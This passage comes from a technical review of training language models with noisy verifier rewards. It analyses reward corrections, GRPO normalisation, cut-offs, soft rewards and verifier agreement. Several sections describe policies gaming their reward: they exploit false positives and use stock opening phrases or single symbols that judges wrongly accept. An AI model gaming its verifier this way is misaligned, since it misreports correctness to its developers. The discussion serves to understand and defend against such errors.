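The method comes from supervised learning. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) showed how to train a classifier on mislabelled examples as if the labels were clean, provided the rates of mislabelling are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) extended the method to reinforcement learning, and El Mansouri et al. and Cai et al. later applied it to language models.

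Let a be the corrected reward for an answer that the verifier accepts, and b the corrected reward for one that it rejects. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability 1 − ρ− and a wrong one with probability ρ+. The corrected reward should average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones:

(1 − ρ−) a + ρ− b = 1

ρ+ a + (1 − ρ+) b = 0

As long as J is not zero, the only solution is a = (1 − ρ+)/J and b = −ρ+/J. A single formula gives both values:

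r̂ = (r̃ − ρ+) / J

Noise changes the expected reward from r* to ρ+ + J r*, and the formula reverses this by subtracting ρ+ and dividing by J.

For the RLHFlow reward model, ρ+ is 0.216, ρ− is 0.324 and J is 0.46. The corrected reward is 0.784/0.46 = 1.70 for a pass and −0.216/0.46 = −0.47 for a fail. A right answer passes 67.6 percent of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.676 × 1.70 − 0.324 × 0.47 = 1. A wrong answer passes 21.6 percent of the time, so its average is 0.216 × 1.70 − 0.784 × 0.47 = 0.

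The formula does not identify which verdicts are mistaken. A wrong answer that the reward model accepts now earns 1.70 instead of 1, and a right answer that it rejects earns −0.47 instead of 0. These errors cancel only when averaged over many rollouts.

### The cost in variance

Dividing by J multiplies the variance of the reward by 1/J². The table shows the corrected rewards for the four measured verifiers and for an artificial one that performs close to chance.

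| Verifier | J | Reward for a pass | Reward for a fail | Variance, policy right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (maths) | 0.59 | 1.67 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| Language-model verifier (maths) | 0.50 | 1.32 | −0.67 | 0.96 |
| RLHFlow 8B (maths) | 0.46 | 1.70 | −0.47 | 1.17 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 0.24 | 1.98 | −2.24 | 4.06 |
| ρ+ = 0.4, ρ− = 0.5 | 0.10 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 24.75 |

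Wang and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the corrected reward is at most 4/J². They also show that a version of Q-learning, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action, needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples with corrected rewards as with clean ones.

The correction enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not change. With the RLHFlow model, a policy that solves half its problems still needs about 4.7 times as many rollouts to get an update as reliable as one from clean rewards.

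### Why GRPO cancels the correction

In the earlier group of 16 rollouts, the verifier accepts four. With the RLHFlow error rates, the corrected reward is 1.70 for accepted rollouts and −0.47 for rejected ones, with a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The GRPO advantages are therefore +1.73 and −0.58, the same as before the correction. They don't change because subtracting the mean removes any constant that the formula adds, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor it multiplies by.

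El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the divisor as well. The ideal divisor would be the standard deviation of the clean rewards, which nobody can observe. They estimate its square, p(1 − p), from the group:

Z = variance of r̂ − [r̄ ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − r̄) ρ+(1 − ρ+)] / J²

Here r̄ is the group's mean corrected reward, and the subtracted term estimates how much of the variance comes from the verifier's errors. The algorithm then divides by √Z.

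Z is right on average but can be far off in a small group, and the experiments used groups of five. With the RLHFlow rates, Z is 0.15 if the reward model accepts one of the five answers, 0.52 if two, 0.42 if three and −0.15 if four. A variance cannot be negative, so the algorithm replaces the negative value with a small positive constant, which can make the advantages in that group very large. On a prompt that the policy solves 75 percent of the time, the reward model accepts exactly four of five answers in about 22 percent of groups. Dr. GRPO avoids the problem because it does not divide by a standard deviation.

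### Measuring the error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the error rates once, before training, on the earlier calibration set of right answers and planted mistakes. They use the same two rates for every prompt throughout training.

They derive how large such a set must be. To estimate J to within a relative error δ, except with probability η, it is enough to have

2 ln(4/η) / (δ² J²)

answers of each kind. For 10 percent precision at 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 4,100 right and 4,100 wrong answers for the RLHFlow model, and about 15,600 of each for RM-Mistral-7B. The 747 of each kind in the GSM8K set guarantee only 23.5 percent for the RLHFlow model and 18.4 percent for AceMath-7B-RM.

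Misjudging the error rates does little harm under Dr. GRPO. El Mansouri and colleagues show that it only multiplies every advantage by the true J divided by the estimated J. But if wrong rates change only the scale of the advantages, it is unclear how much correct rates can help.

The calibration set also uses 1,494 GSM8K problems with known answers, which a developer could instead train on with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues do not compare the two uses.

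Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates without known answers. Their method collects many noisy rewards for the same action in the same situation, infers the true reward from them, and uses it to calculate the error rates. This suits simple control tasks better than language models, which seldom write the same long answer twice. Repeated scoring also wouldn't reveal the errors of a deterministic verifier, because it makes the same mistake every time.

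### Results with artificial noise

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction mostly on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the models' final accuracy on GSM8K under Dr. GRPO, with randomly flipped rewards and an algorithm that used the true flip rates.

| ρ+, ρ− | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
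| 0, 0 (clean) | 1 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

For Qwen, the correction recovered between a fifth and just over half of the performance lost to noise. For Llama under light noise, the corrected runs beat the clean run by about five points, although an unbiased reward can at best match a clean one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in control tasks and conjectured that the extra noise encourages exploration. A simpler possibility is that the clean Llama run turned out badly by chance, since El Mansouri and colleagues trained each setting with one fixed seed.

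On the harder MATH benchmark, with a J of 0.3, the correction raised Qwen3-4B's score from 24.9 to 31.6 percent, still far below the 52.2 percent it reached with clean rewards. The noise made little difference to Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 52.6 percent without the correction, 53.0 with it and 52.8 with clean rewards.

### Results with real reward models

With real reward models, the algorithm had to use its estimates of the error rates. These results are for Dr. GRPO on GSM8K (mathematics) and APPS (code).

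| Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow 8B (maths) | 72.61 | 74.88 | 2.27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM (maths) | 70.90 | 73.20 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow 8B (maths) | 63.98 | 68.50 | 4.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM (maths) | 52.52 | 59.21 | 6.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 9.01 | 10.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 8.55 | 8.68 | 0.13 |

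The run that had done worst in mathematics gained the most, 6.7 points. The smallest gain, on code, amounts to solving about five more of the 3,765 test problems.

The uncorrected scores suggest that the estimated error rates describe these reward models poorly. Training with the RLHFlow model, whose estimated J is 0.46, brought Qwen to 72.6 percent and Llama to 64.0, while training with random flips at a slightly better J of 0.5 brought them to only 65.9 and 53.0. AceMath-7B-RM has the higher J of the two mathematics models but produced the weaker policies, with and without the correction. Either the reward models make different errors on the policies' own answers than on the planted mistakes, or their errors are far from random.

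El Mansouri and colleagues also tried correcting the reward in ordinary GRPO while still dividing by the corrected reward's standard deviation. As shown above, this leaves every advantage unchanged, so it amounts to rerunning the uncorrected algorithm. Yet accuracy fell by 3.7 points with the RLHFlow model, rose by 0.8 with AceMath-7B-RM and fell by 0.3 with artificial noise. Their theory predicts no change, so the 3.7-point drop is better evidence of how much two equivalent runs can differ. They instead read it as confirmation that the divisor needs correcting too. The full correction, with √Z as the divisor, gained 2.2 to 2.8 points over uncorrected GRPO in the same three settings, which is smaller than the 3.7-point difference between equivalent runs.

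### A correction that needs only the false negative rate

Cai and colleagues derive two corrections. Their backward correction is the unbiased reward above, which requires both error rates. Their forward correction requires only ρ− and reweights the terms of the gradient so that the expected update points in the same direction as it would with noise-free rewards.

It may seem odd that one rate is enough. Consider giving each accepted answer a weight of ρ− and each rejected answer a weight of −(1 − ρ−). The average weight is then

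right answers: (1 − ρ−) ρ− − ρ− (1 − ρ−) = 0

wrong answers: ρ+ ρ− − (1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) = −J

With the RLHFlow error rates, a pass counts as +0.324 and a fail counts as −0.676. Correct answers then average 0 and wrong answers average −0.46, so training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones. The false positive rate affects only the size of the gap between these two averages.

The forward correction's weights never exceed 1 in size, however small J is. When J is 0.1 and ρ− is 0.5, they are +0.5 and −0.5, while the backward correction gives +6 and −4. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues' finding that the forward correction is more stable under heavy noise.

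The weights also equal the noisy reward minus a constant, 1 − ρ−. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected policy gradient, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. With random errors, the uncorrected reward already gives a gradient that points in the clean direction on average. So if these weights replace the advantages, they change the baseline and the size of the fluctuations, and a mistaken ρ− does not turn the average update away from right answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that the weights, like the backward correction, must be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

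To estimate ρ− during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck about 10 percent of the answers that a rule rejects. Suppose the rule accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 600. If the model rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and finds six correct, about 60 of the 600 should be correct. The rule has then rejected an estimated 60 of 460 correct answers, so the estimate of ρ− is 13 percent. Unlike an estimate from a calibration set, this one is updated as the policy's answers change.

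The estimate depends on the second verifier's accuracy, however. If that verifier had the error rates Cai and colleagues measured for a language-model verifier on MATH-500 (ρ+ of 0.336 and ρ− of 0.162), it would approve about 23 of the 60 answers, and the estimate would be 37 percent instead of 13. Most of the apparent false negatives would be wrong answers that the second verifier had accepted.

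Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier rejected right answers because of their format, training with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. They also found that uncorrected noise could damage abilities outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

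The 10.8-point gain is hard to attribute to removing bias. Errors that depend on format are systematic, so they violate the derivation's assumptions, and no single ρ− describes them.

### Is the correction just a higher learning rate?

Egashira and colleagues describe the correction of Cai and colleagues as "effectively a change in learning rate". For Dr. GRPO with one pair of rates, a line of algebra bears this out:

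r̂ᵢ − mean(r̂) = (r̃ᵢ − ρ+)/J − (mean(r̃) − ρ+)/J = (r̃ᵢ − mean(r̃))/J

The false positive rate cancels, and every advantage in every group grows by the same factor, 1/J. With the RLHFlow rates, the advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the group of 16 become +1.63 and −0.54. The corrected run rewards the same wrong answers as the uncorrected one, in the same proportions.

The KL penalty is the only term that the correction does not enlarge:

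(1/J) × reward gradient − β × KL gradient = (1/J) × [reward gradient − J β × KL gradient]

Under plain gradient descent, correcting the reward is therefore equivalent to training on the uncorrected reward with the learning rate multiplied by 1/J and β multiplied by J. For the RLHFlow model, the learning rate would be 2.2 times as high and β would be 0.0046 instead of 0.01.

The correction achieves more in supervised learning, where a classifier trained on flipped labels learns the wrong probabilities and the corrected loss recovers the right ones. In reinforcement learning with random errors and a positive J, the policy that earns the most noisy reward also earns the most clean reward, so the goal doesn't need correcting. The size of the reward matters only relative to something else, such as the KL penalty.

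The AdamW optimiser largely cancels such a uniform factor, so most of the learning-rate effect disappears as well. El Mansouri and colleagues also scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1.0, so when both the corrected and the uncorrected gradient exceed that limit, the factor disappears before it reaches the optimiser. The main remaining effect is the weaker KL penalty, but by the recursion described earlier, a β of 0.01 is already too small to measurably change the endpoint.

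Theory thus gives little reason to expect gains of several points. Yet the corrected run did better in all 18 Dr. GRPO comparisons described here, including those with artificial noise, and luck alone is unlikely to explain that. The KL penalty may have held back the ten-epoch runs more than the endpoint calculation implies, or the limit on gradient size may have changed how much each batch counted.

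Only Qwen's gains follow the pattern expected from a change of scale. Its gains on GSM8K rise steadily from 0.7 to 8.0 points as J falls. Llama gained 10.4 points at a J of 0.8, where the correction multiplies the advantages by 1.25, but only 3.6 points at a J of 0.1, where it multiplies them by ten.

A direct test would be to train on the uncorrected reward with the learning rate divided by J and β multiplied by J. El Mansouri and colleagues did not include this control. If it matched the corrected runs, the formula would still be useful for setting those two values from measured error rates instead of by trial and error.

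Larger training steps would not make up for a bad verifier, though. They are a sensible response if noise mainly slows training, as Rad and colleagues conclude, but they also magnify the random part of each update. More rollouts reduce that random part, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that noisy runs stayed behind clean ones even with more rollouts.

### When the correction changes more than the scale

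Under GRPO, dividing by √Z changes the relative weight of prompts. With ρ+ = ρ− = 0.25 and an accurate Z, the correction doubles the signal on prompts the policy solves half the time and triples it on those it solves 10 percent of the time, which no single learning rate can do. The correction also brings back the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts that Liu and colleagues objected to and that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove.

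The scale also matters when the reward has several parts. If a program loses 0.25 for a missing code block and gains a noisy reward of 1 for passing the tests, a low J shrinks only the test reward, and the correction restores its size relative to the penalty.

In tasks with a reward at every step, even the constant ρ+ matters. An agent that survives longer collects more false rewards, so noise can make survival more rewarding than success. Wang and colleagues tested their correction on such tasks. On five Atari games, it raised PPO's average score by 84.6 percent when 10 percent of rewards were wrong and by 80.8 percent when 30 percent were. These gains are weak evidence that the correction helps language models that receive one reward at the end of an answer.

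The most important case is a verifier whose error rates differ between prompts. Suppose J is 0.9 for problems with numerical answers and 0.3 for problems with answers in words. Without correction, the learning signal in Dr. GRPO is three times as strong for the numerical problems. A global correction with a J of 0.6 enlarges both signals but keeps this ratio, while separate corrections make the signals equal. Equal signals are not necessarily better, because separate corrections multiply the variance of the reward by 11 on the problems with answers in words and by only 1.2 on the numerical ones. When rollouts are scarce, it may be better to give less weight to prompts on which the verifier is less reliable.

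El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows the error rates to depend on the prompt, but they estimated only one global pair and left rates for different prompt types or difficulties to future work. *CleanRM* (2026) solves the same two equations with rates that vary by input. It applies them to a reward model's training loss, so the correction happens before policy training begins.

A global pair of error rates can be far off for a question whose answer key is wrong. In the earlier example, the key was the policy's most common mistake, which gave ρ+ = 0.47, ρ− = 1 and J = −0.47 for that question. With these rates, the formula gives a pass a reward of −1.13 and a fail +1, so training would discourage the mistake. But anyone who knew those rates would know that the key was wrong and could replace it. With the global J of 0.46, the correction more than doubles the push towards the mistake. The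 forward correction also failed when Zhu and Kang tested it on wrong labels of this kind.

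## Can a weak reward model's scores be recalibrated?

Besides correcting the reward for known error rates, which leaves the verifier's verdicts unchanged, a developer can calibrate the reward model score behind those verdicts. Calibration uses a set of labelled answers to make the score match the actual chance that an answer is right. It normally doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so with a binary reward it can do no more than moving the cut-off would. Reducing false positives and false negatives at the same time requires information that the score does not contain.

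### A bonus for reasoning phrases

Lv and colleagues took that extra information from the policy's reasoning. They had earlier rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using 40 stock phrases, whether or not its answers were right. This raised its MATH-500 score to a peak of 70.21 percent before the score declined. They inferred that good reasoning patterns deserve some reward even when the result is wrong, and used the phrases to supplement their weak reward models on open-ended questions.

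The phrases, such as "We know that", were common in the outputs of a model trained on mathematics with clean rewards. The phrase score f is the share of the 40 phrases that occur at least once in the reasoning, minus a repetition penalty, and it cannot fall below zero. The penalty is the number of different 20-word sequences that occur more than once, divided by the total number of 20-word sequences. If the reward model gives the final answer a score of s, the policy receives

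reward = s + 0.1 f if s is below 0.5

reward = s otherwise

If an answer scores 0.30 and its reasoning contains 20 of the phrases without repetition, the reward is 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35.

The policy trained with the 65 percent accurate reward model trailed the one trained with the 85 percent accurate model by about 25 points in net win rate without the bonus and by 8 with it. The bonus also helped the policy trained with the 85 percent model. The largest net win rate of a policy trained with the bonus over one trained without it was 30 points. A wider spread of scores cannot explain these gains, because the variance of the scores fell slightly for both reward models, from 0.067 to 0.065 and from 0.194 to 0.189.

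### Does the bonus correct errors?

Lv and colleagues call this method "calibration", but the term overstates what it does, because the bonus goes to every answer with a low score, including those that deserve one. They accept this because they think bad answers can also contain useful reasoning. But then the bonus is a second reward for a style of reasoning, and it may have little to do with the reward model's errors. It would correct false negatives only if underrated answers contained more of the phrases than answers that were rightly rated low, which Lv and colleagues did not measure. A useful control would give the bonus to all answers, whatever their score. If the policy improved just as much, correcting errors would not explain the improvement.

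The method also does not correct false positives. Lv and colleagues considered lowering high scores when the reasoning lacked the phrases, but they had no principled way to choose the discount. A large discount could make the phrases dominate the reward and bring back the endless reasoning that stopped the phrase-only run. They leave this as an open question.

The cut-off at 0.5 can reverse the ranking of two answers. An answer that scores 0.49 receives a reward of 0.59 if its reasoning contains all 40 phrases, while a better answer that scores 0.55 receives 0.55 regardless of its reasoning. These reversals occur only within 0.1 of the cut-off, but a weak reward model's scores tend to cluster there.

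The evidence for the gains is also fairly weak. Lv and colleagues chose the weight of 0.1 by watching the length of the policy's answers, not their quality. They then compared the trained policies on 200 questions, which gives each net win rate a standard error of 5 to 7 points. The deficit shrank by 17 points, from 25 to 8. If the two comparisons are independent, the standard error of that improvement is about 7 to 10 points, so the improvement is about two standard errors. The remaining deficit of 8 points could be due to chance.

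Part of the gain may also come from more detailed answers. The criteria for both GPT-4o and the human judges included the amount of information, and in the examples Lv and colleagues print, the bonus led to more detailed code and comments. However, the human judges were told not to favour an answer for its length. Both they and GPT-4o saw only the final answers, so longer reasoning could not sway them directly.

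### Moving the cut-off

If the reward were binary, adding the bonus before applying the cut-off would let some answers pass with lower scores. An answer with all 40 phrases would pass with a score of 0.40. A developer can also move the cut-off for every answer, without using phrases. A higher cut-off leads to fewer false positives but more false negatives, and a lower one does the opposite.

Suppose 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones score at least 0.5, while 30 percent of right answers and 1 percent of wrong ones score at least 0.9. The table compares 0.5 and 0.9 as cut-offs. Its last three columns show the factor by which the number of rollouts must grow to make an update as reliable as one from clean rewards, calculated with the earlier variance formula for random errors.

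| Cut-off | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Precision, policy right 10% of the time | Rollouts needed, policy right 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 23% | 10.1 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 77% | 5.0 | 6.2 | 26 |

A developer who wants the highest precision would choose 0.9, and one who wants the highest J would choose 0.5. Gupta and Joshi list the choice between these two goals as an open disagreement. They say that Plesner and colleagues, in their April 2026 noise study, advise prioritising precision, while Rad and colleagues advise maximising J rather than precision alone.

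The two studies agree more than this suggests. Plesner and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that they do not establish "a general precision–recall preference", since swapping the two error rates leaves the distribution of advantages in their design practically unchanged. Their experiment with language models as verifiers doesn't establish one either, because each verifier judged a different policy's work. Rad and colleagues recommend measuring J early, because no amount of computation can make training work when J is zero or negative. They also warn that false positives are especially dangerous at a given J.

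In the example, neither goal always gives the better cut-off. The strict cut-off halves the number of rollouts needed when the policy is right 10 percent of the time, but more than triples it when the policy is right 90 percent of the time. The two cut-offs are equally good at a success rate of about 28 percent. If errors are random, the best cut-off maximises the GRPO factor from earlier, J σ/σ̃, which is also the correlation between the reward and correctness. This factor depends on the policy's success rate, so a developer could start with a strict cut-off and relax it as the policy improves.

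Systematic errors strengthen the case for a strict cut-off. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, policies exploited false positives but mostly learned to avoid false negatives. However, raising the cut-off removes an exploitable false positive only if the answers that trigger it score below the new cut-off. If a stock opening phrase raises a worthless answer's score to 0.95, the answer would still pass both cut-offs in the example.

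### Keeping the confidence

A cut-off at 0.5 gives answers scored 0.51 and 0.99 the same reward. A soft reward preserves the difference by using the score itself as the reward. In theory, this is the best use of a calibrated score, because no reward computed from the score correlates more strongly with correctness than the calibrated probability itself. Suppose a calibrated reward model scores a quarter of all answers at 0.9, a quarter at 0.6, a quarter at 0.4 and a quarter at 0.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, its accuracy is 75 percent, and the policy needs four times as many rollouts as with clean rewards. With the scores themselves, the policy needs only 2.9 times as many.

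Real scores are rarely so well calibrated, especially on answers from a policy that keeps changing. Soft rewards are also easier to hack, since even a small gain in the score raises the reward. GRPO can make this worse because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, seven score 0.01 and one scores 0.03. The answer that scores 0.03 gets an advantage of +2.65, as large as if it were the only right one. With a cut-off above 0.03, all eight would get a reward of 0 and there would be no update.

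Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, compared soft and binary rewards on questions with free-form answers. Their verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model, compared the last line of each response with an expert's reference answer and replied yes or no. The binary reward was this reply. The soft reward was the probability of "yes" if the verifier said yes, and one minus the probability of "no" if it said no. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions in each domain with three policy-gradient algorithms and a KL penalty. The table shows the share of test questions that the trained policies answered correctly.

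| Algorithm | College exams, binary | College exams, soft | School maths, binary | School maths, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3% | 31.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1% | 29.0% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 30.0% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Soft rewards helped on the college exams with two of the three algorithms and made little difference in mathematics. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifier's probabilities in mathematics were close to 0 or 1, so soft and binary rewards were almost the same. Exam answers in subjects such as law and medicine are harder to compare with a reference, so the verifier's probabilities are less extreme and the two rewards differ more.

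However, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both graded the trained policies in this test and supplied the verdicts on which Su and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter verifier. A policy could therefore score higher by learning what this family of graders accepts, without answering more questions correctly. The grader's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, though, which makes a large distortion less likely.

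A soft score also has to track correctness. Su and colleagues tried rewarding answers for the share of words they had in common with the reference. Training with this rule and REINFORCE lowered the policy's mathematics score from 43.4 to 41.7 percent. Training instead with a binary rule that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer raised the score to 57.2 percent. The soft rule gave correct answers less reward when they used extra words.

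Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy trained on its own majority answers, and a verifier with a precision of only 25 to 39 percent helped choose the majority. When the verifier's verdicts gave some votes more weight, training beat the ordinary majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verdicts to discard votes did harm. Low precision alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a verifier, as long as the training method does not treat its verdicts as final.

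### Requiring two verifiers to agree

A second verifier can supply information that the first one's score lacks. If an answer must pass both, a wrong answer earns a reward only when both verifiers err. If their errors are independent, false positive rates of p and q combine to pq, so two verifiers with rates of 0.3 have a combined rate of 0.09. The false negative rate rises because either verifier can reject a right answer, so two false negative rates of 0.2 combine to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

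Whether J improves depends on which error is more common. For two verifiers with the same error rates and independent errors, requiring agreement gives

new J = J × (1 + ρ+ − ρ−)

Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer therefore raises J only if they accept wrong answers at a higher rate than they reject right ones. With two verifiers like the language-model verifier described earlier, J would rise from 0.50 to 0.59. With two like AceMath-7B-RM, which rarely accepts a wrong answer, it would fall from 0.59 to 0.37. Accepting answers that pass either verifier would be better for that pair, raising J to 0.81.

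In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar studied the effect of requiring a judge to agree with the verifier when training with MaxRL. This algorithm is particularly sensitive to false positives because it gives rare successes even more weight than GRPO does. The only rewarded answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +15 under MaxRL, compared with +3.87 under GRPO. They took recorded answers to number puzzles, flipped 10 percent of the rewards at random and calculated how much of the gradient's weight fell on false positives. The share was 30.8 percent with the noisy verifier alone and 4.0 percent when a simulated judge with a 10 percent error rate had to agree. With a real judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 12.4 percent, because that judge accepted about 25 percent of wrong answers. It also rejected about 6 percent of right ones.

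This calculation involved no training. Budianu and Bejar trained with the agreement rule only in a toy problem with 48 prompts and 12 possible actions. 10 percent flips lowered MaxRL's success rate from 0.665 to 0.455, and the rule raised it to 0.591. RLOO, a more conventional algorithm, reached 0.827 under the same noise without a second verifier, so changing the algorithm helped more in this case. With no noise, the rule lowered MaxRL's success rate slightly, to 0.641, because the judge rejected some right answers.

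The test with the real judge was also favourable to the method in one important respect. The flips were random, so the judge's errors were bound to be independent of them. Two real verifiers may make the same mistakes. To allow for this, Budianu and Bejar replace pq with

c p + (1 − c) pq

where c is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the second verifier repeats every false positive of the first. In the toy problem, the benefit shrank steadily as c rose and vanished at 1.

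### How correlated are judges' errors?

Judges' errors appear to be strongly correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation c, the usual formula for the effective number of votes, 9/(1 + 8c), gives a c of about 0.44. The table uses this value for two verifiers with the error rates of the language-model verifier.

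| Rule | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Precision, policy right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 22% |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 41% |
| Both must accept, correlation 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 29% |

With this much correlation, adding a second verifier improves precision only about a third as much as it would if the two were independent. Methods meant to account for the correlation when combining votes have given mixed results. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent voting. In another, they beat a simple majority vote on most benchmarks. Neither study tested them in reinforcement learning.

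Correlation between two verifiers' errors matters most when a policy can learn to trigger those errors, because it needs to find only one kind of answer that both verifiers accept. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers 80.6 percent of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B did so 66.8 percent of the time. Even if these errors were independent, both judges would accept about 54 percent of such empty answers. GPT-o1 accepted only 6.0 percent, so a pair that includes it would accept at most that share. A second verifier that rejects known triggers therefore protects against them better than one that is only accurate on ordinary answers.

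## Do regularisation and more robust training algorithms help?

A developer can also keep the noisy reward and change how the policy learns from it, by limiting policy updates, averaging over more rollouts or improving the critic. Several of these techniques raise scores when the reward is noisy, but they may raise scores just as much when it is clean, so a higher score alone does not show that a technique resists noise. Testing for noise resistance requires training on both clean and noisy rewards, with and without the technique, and few studies include all four runs.

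### The KL penalty

A KL penalty can hold back a policy that is learning to trigger the verifier's errors, but it also holds back one that is learning from a weakened signal. As shown earlier, random errors with a J of 0.5 have the same effect as doubling the penalty.

The protective effect is easiest to see in the earlier trigger example. At the start, 1 percent of rollouts contain the trigger and 19.8 percent are right. With Dr. GRPO, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the weight of every rewarded answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), so right answers stay about 20 times as common as answers with the trigger. With a β of 1, the policy is right 40 percent of the time and uses the trigger 2 percent of the time. As β approaches zero, these shares approach 95 and 5 percent, whereas the same policy collapsed without a penalty.

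However, a light penalty does little to steer training towards that policy. A fully collapsed policy gets the same reward as one that gives only accepted answers in their original proportions, and its penalty is only 3.0β higher. This difference is 0.03 at the β of 0.01 that El Mansouri and colleagues used and 0.003 at DeepSeek-AI's β of 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so a trigger that had spread before a replacement would become part of the new reference.

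The protection also depends on the reference model. If half of its accepted answers are wrong, so are half of the best policy's. Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, A and B, and only one of them is right. The training record is the same whichever one is right, so an update that makes B less probable reduces errors if B is wrong but loses right answers if B is right. Therefore no method that relies only on the verifier's feedback, including regularisation, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers. A regularisation penalty can still help when the reference model happens to favour right answers.

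For random errors, one theoretical result even favours a lighter penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much a round of GRPO improves the policy. The bound subtracts a term for moving the policy, which is proportional to (1 − σ)/σ with clean rewards and to |J − σ̃|/σ̃ with noisy ones. When the policy is right 1 percent of the time, this factor is about 9 with clean rewards but only about 0.15 with noisy rewards at ρ+ = ρ− = 0.25. The bound therefore allows larger moves under noise. But it describes the average update, and small groups produce arbitrary updates, which is a good reason to keep moves small.

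Experiments provide little evidence about which effect matters more. El Mansouri and colleagues kept β at 0.01, and Zhu and Kang used no penalty in their mathematics runs, so neither study isolates the penalty's effect. Rad and colleagues recommend the penalty for stability, but not as a substitute for a better signal.

### Clipping

Clipping limits the effect of correct rewards as well as wrong ones. It also complicates the claim that noise only scales the update. When a flipped reward reverses a token's advantage, the opposite clipping limit applies, so updates from flipped and correct rewards no longer cancel exactly, as Plesner and colleagues point out for their group flips.

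El Mansouri and colleagues left clipping out of their main experiments but tested it in a short ablation. They used Dr. GRPO to train Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K for 50 steps, with three levels of random flips and four clipping settings. The table shows accuracy in percent, with and without their reward correction.

| Clipping (permitted ratio) | J = 0.7, uncorrected | J = 0.7, corrected | J = 0.5, uncorrected | J = 0.5, corrected | J = 0.3, uncorrected | J = 0.3, corrected |
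|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.0 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| DAPO (0.80 to 1.28) | 57.4 | 59.6 | 52.8 | 57.8 | 47.8 | 54.8 |
| PPO (0.80 to 1.20) | 57.0 | 61.0 | 53.8 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 56.2 |
| Tight (0.90 to 1.15) | 50.3 | 51.4 | 43.6 | 44.4 | 34.4 | 33.1 |

The two moderate settings raised the uncorrected scores by about 6 points at every noise level. The correction added another 2 to 8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore conclude that clipping stabilises training but does not remove the bias caused by the errors. For random errors under Dr. GRPO, this bias only makes the average update smaller, as shown earlier.

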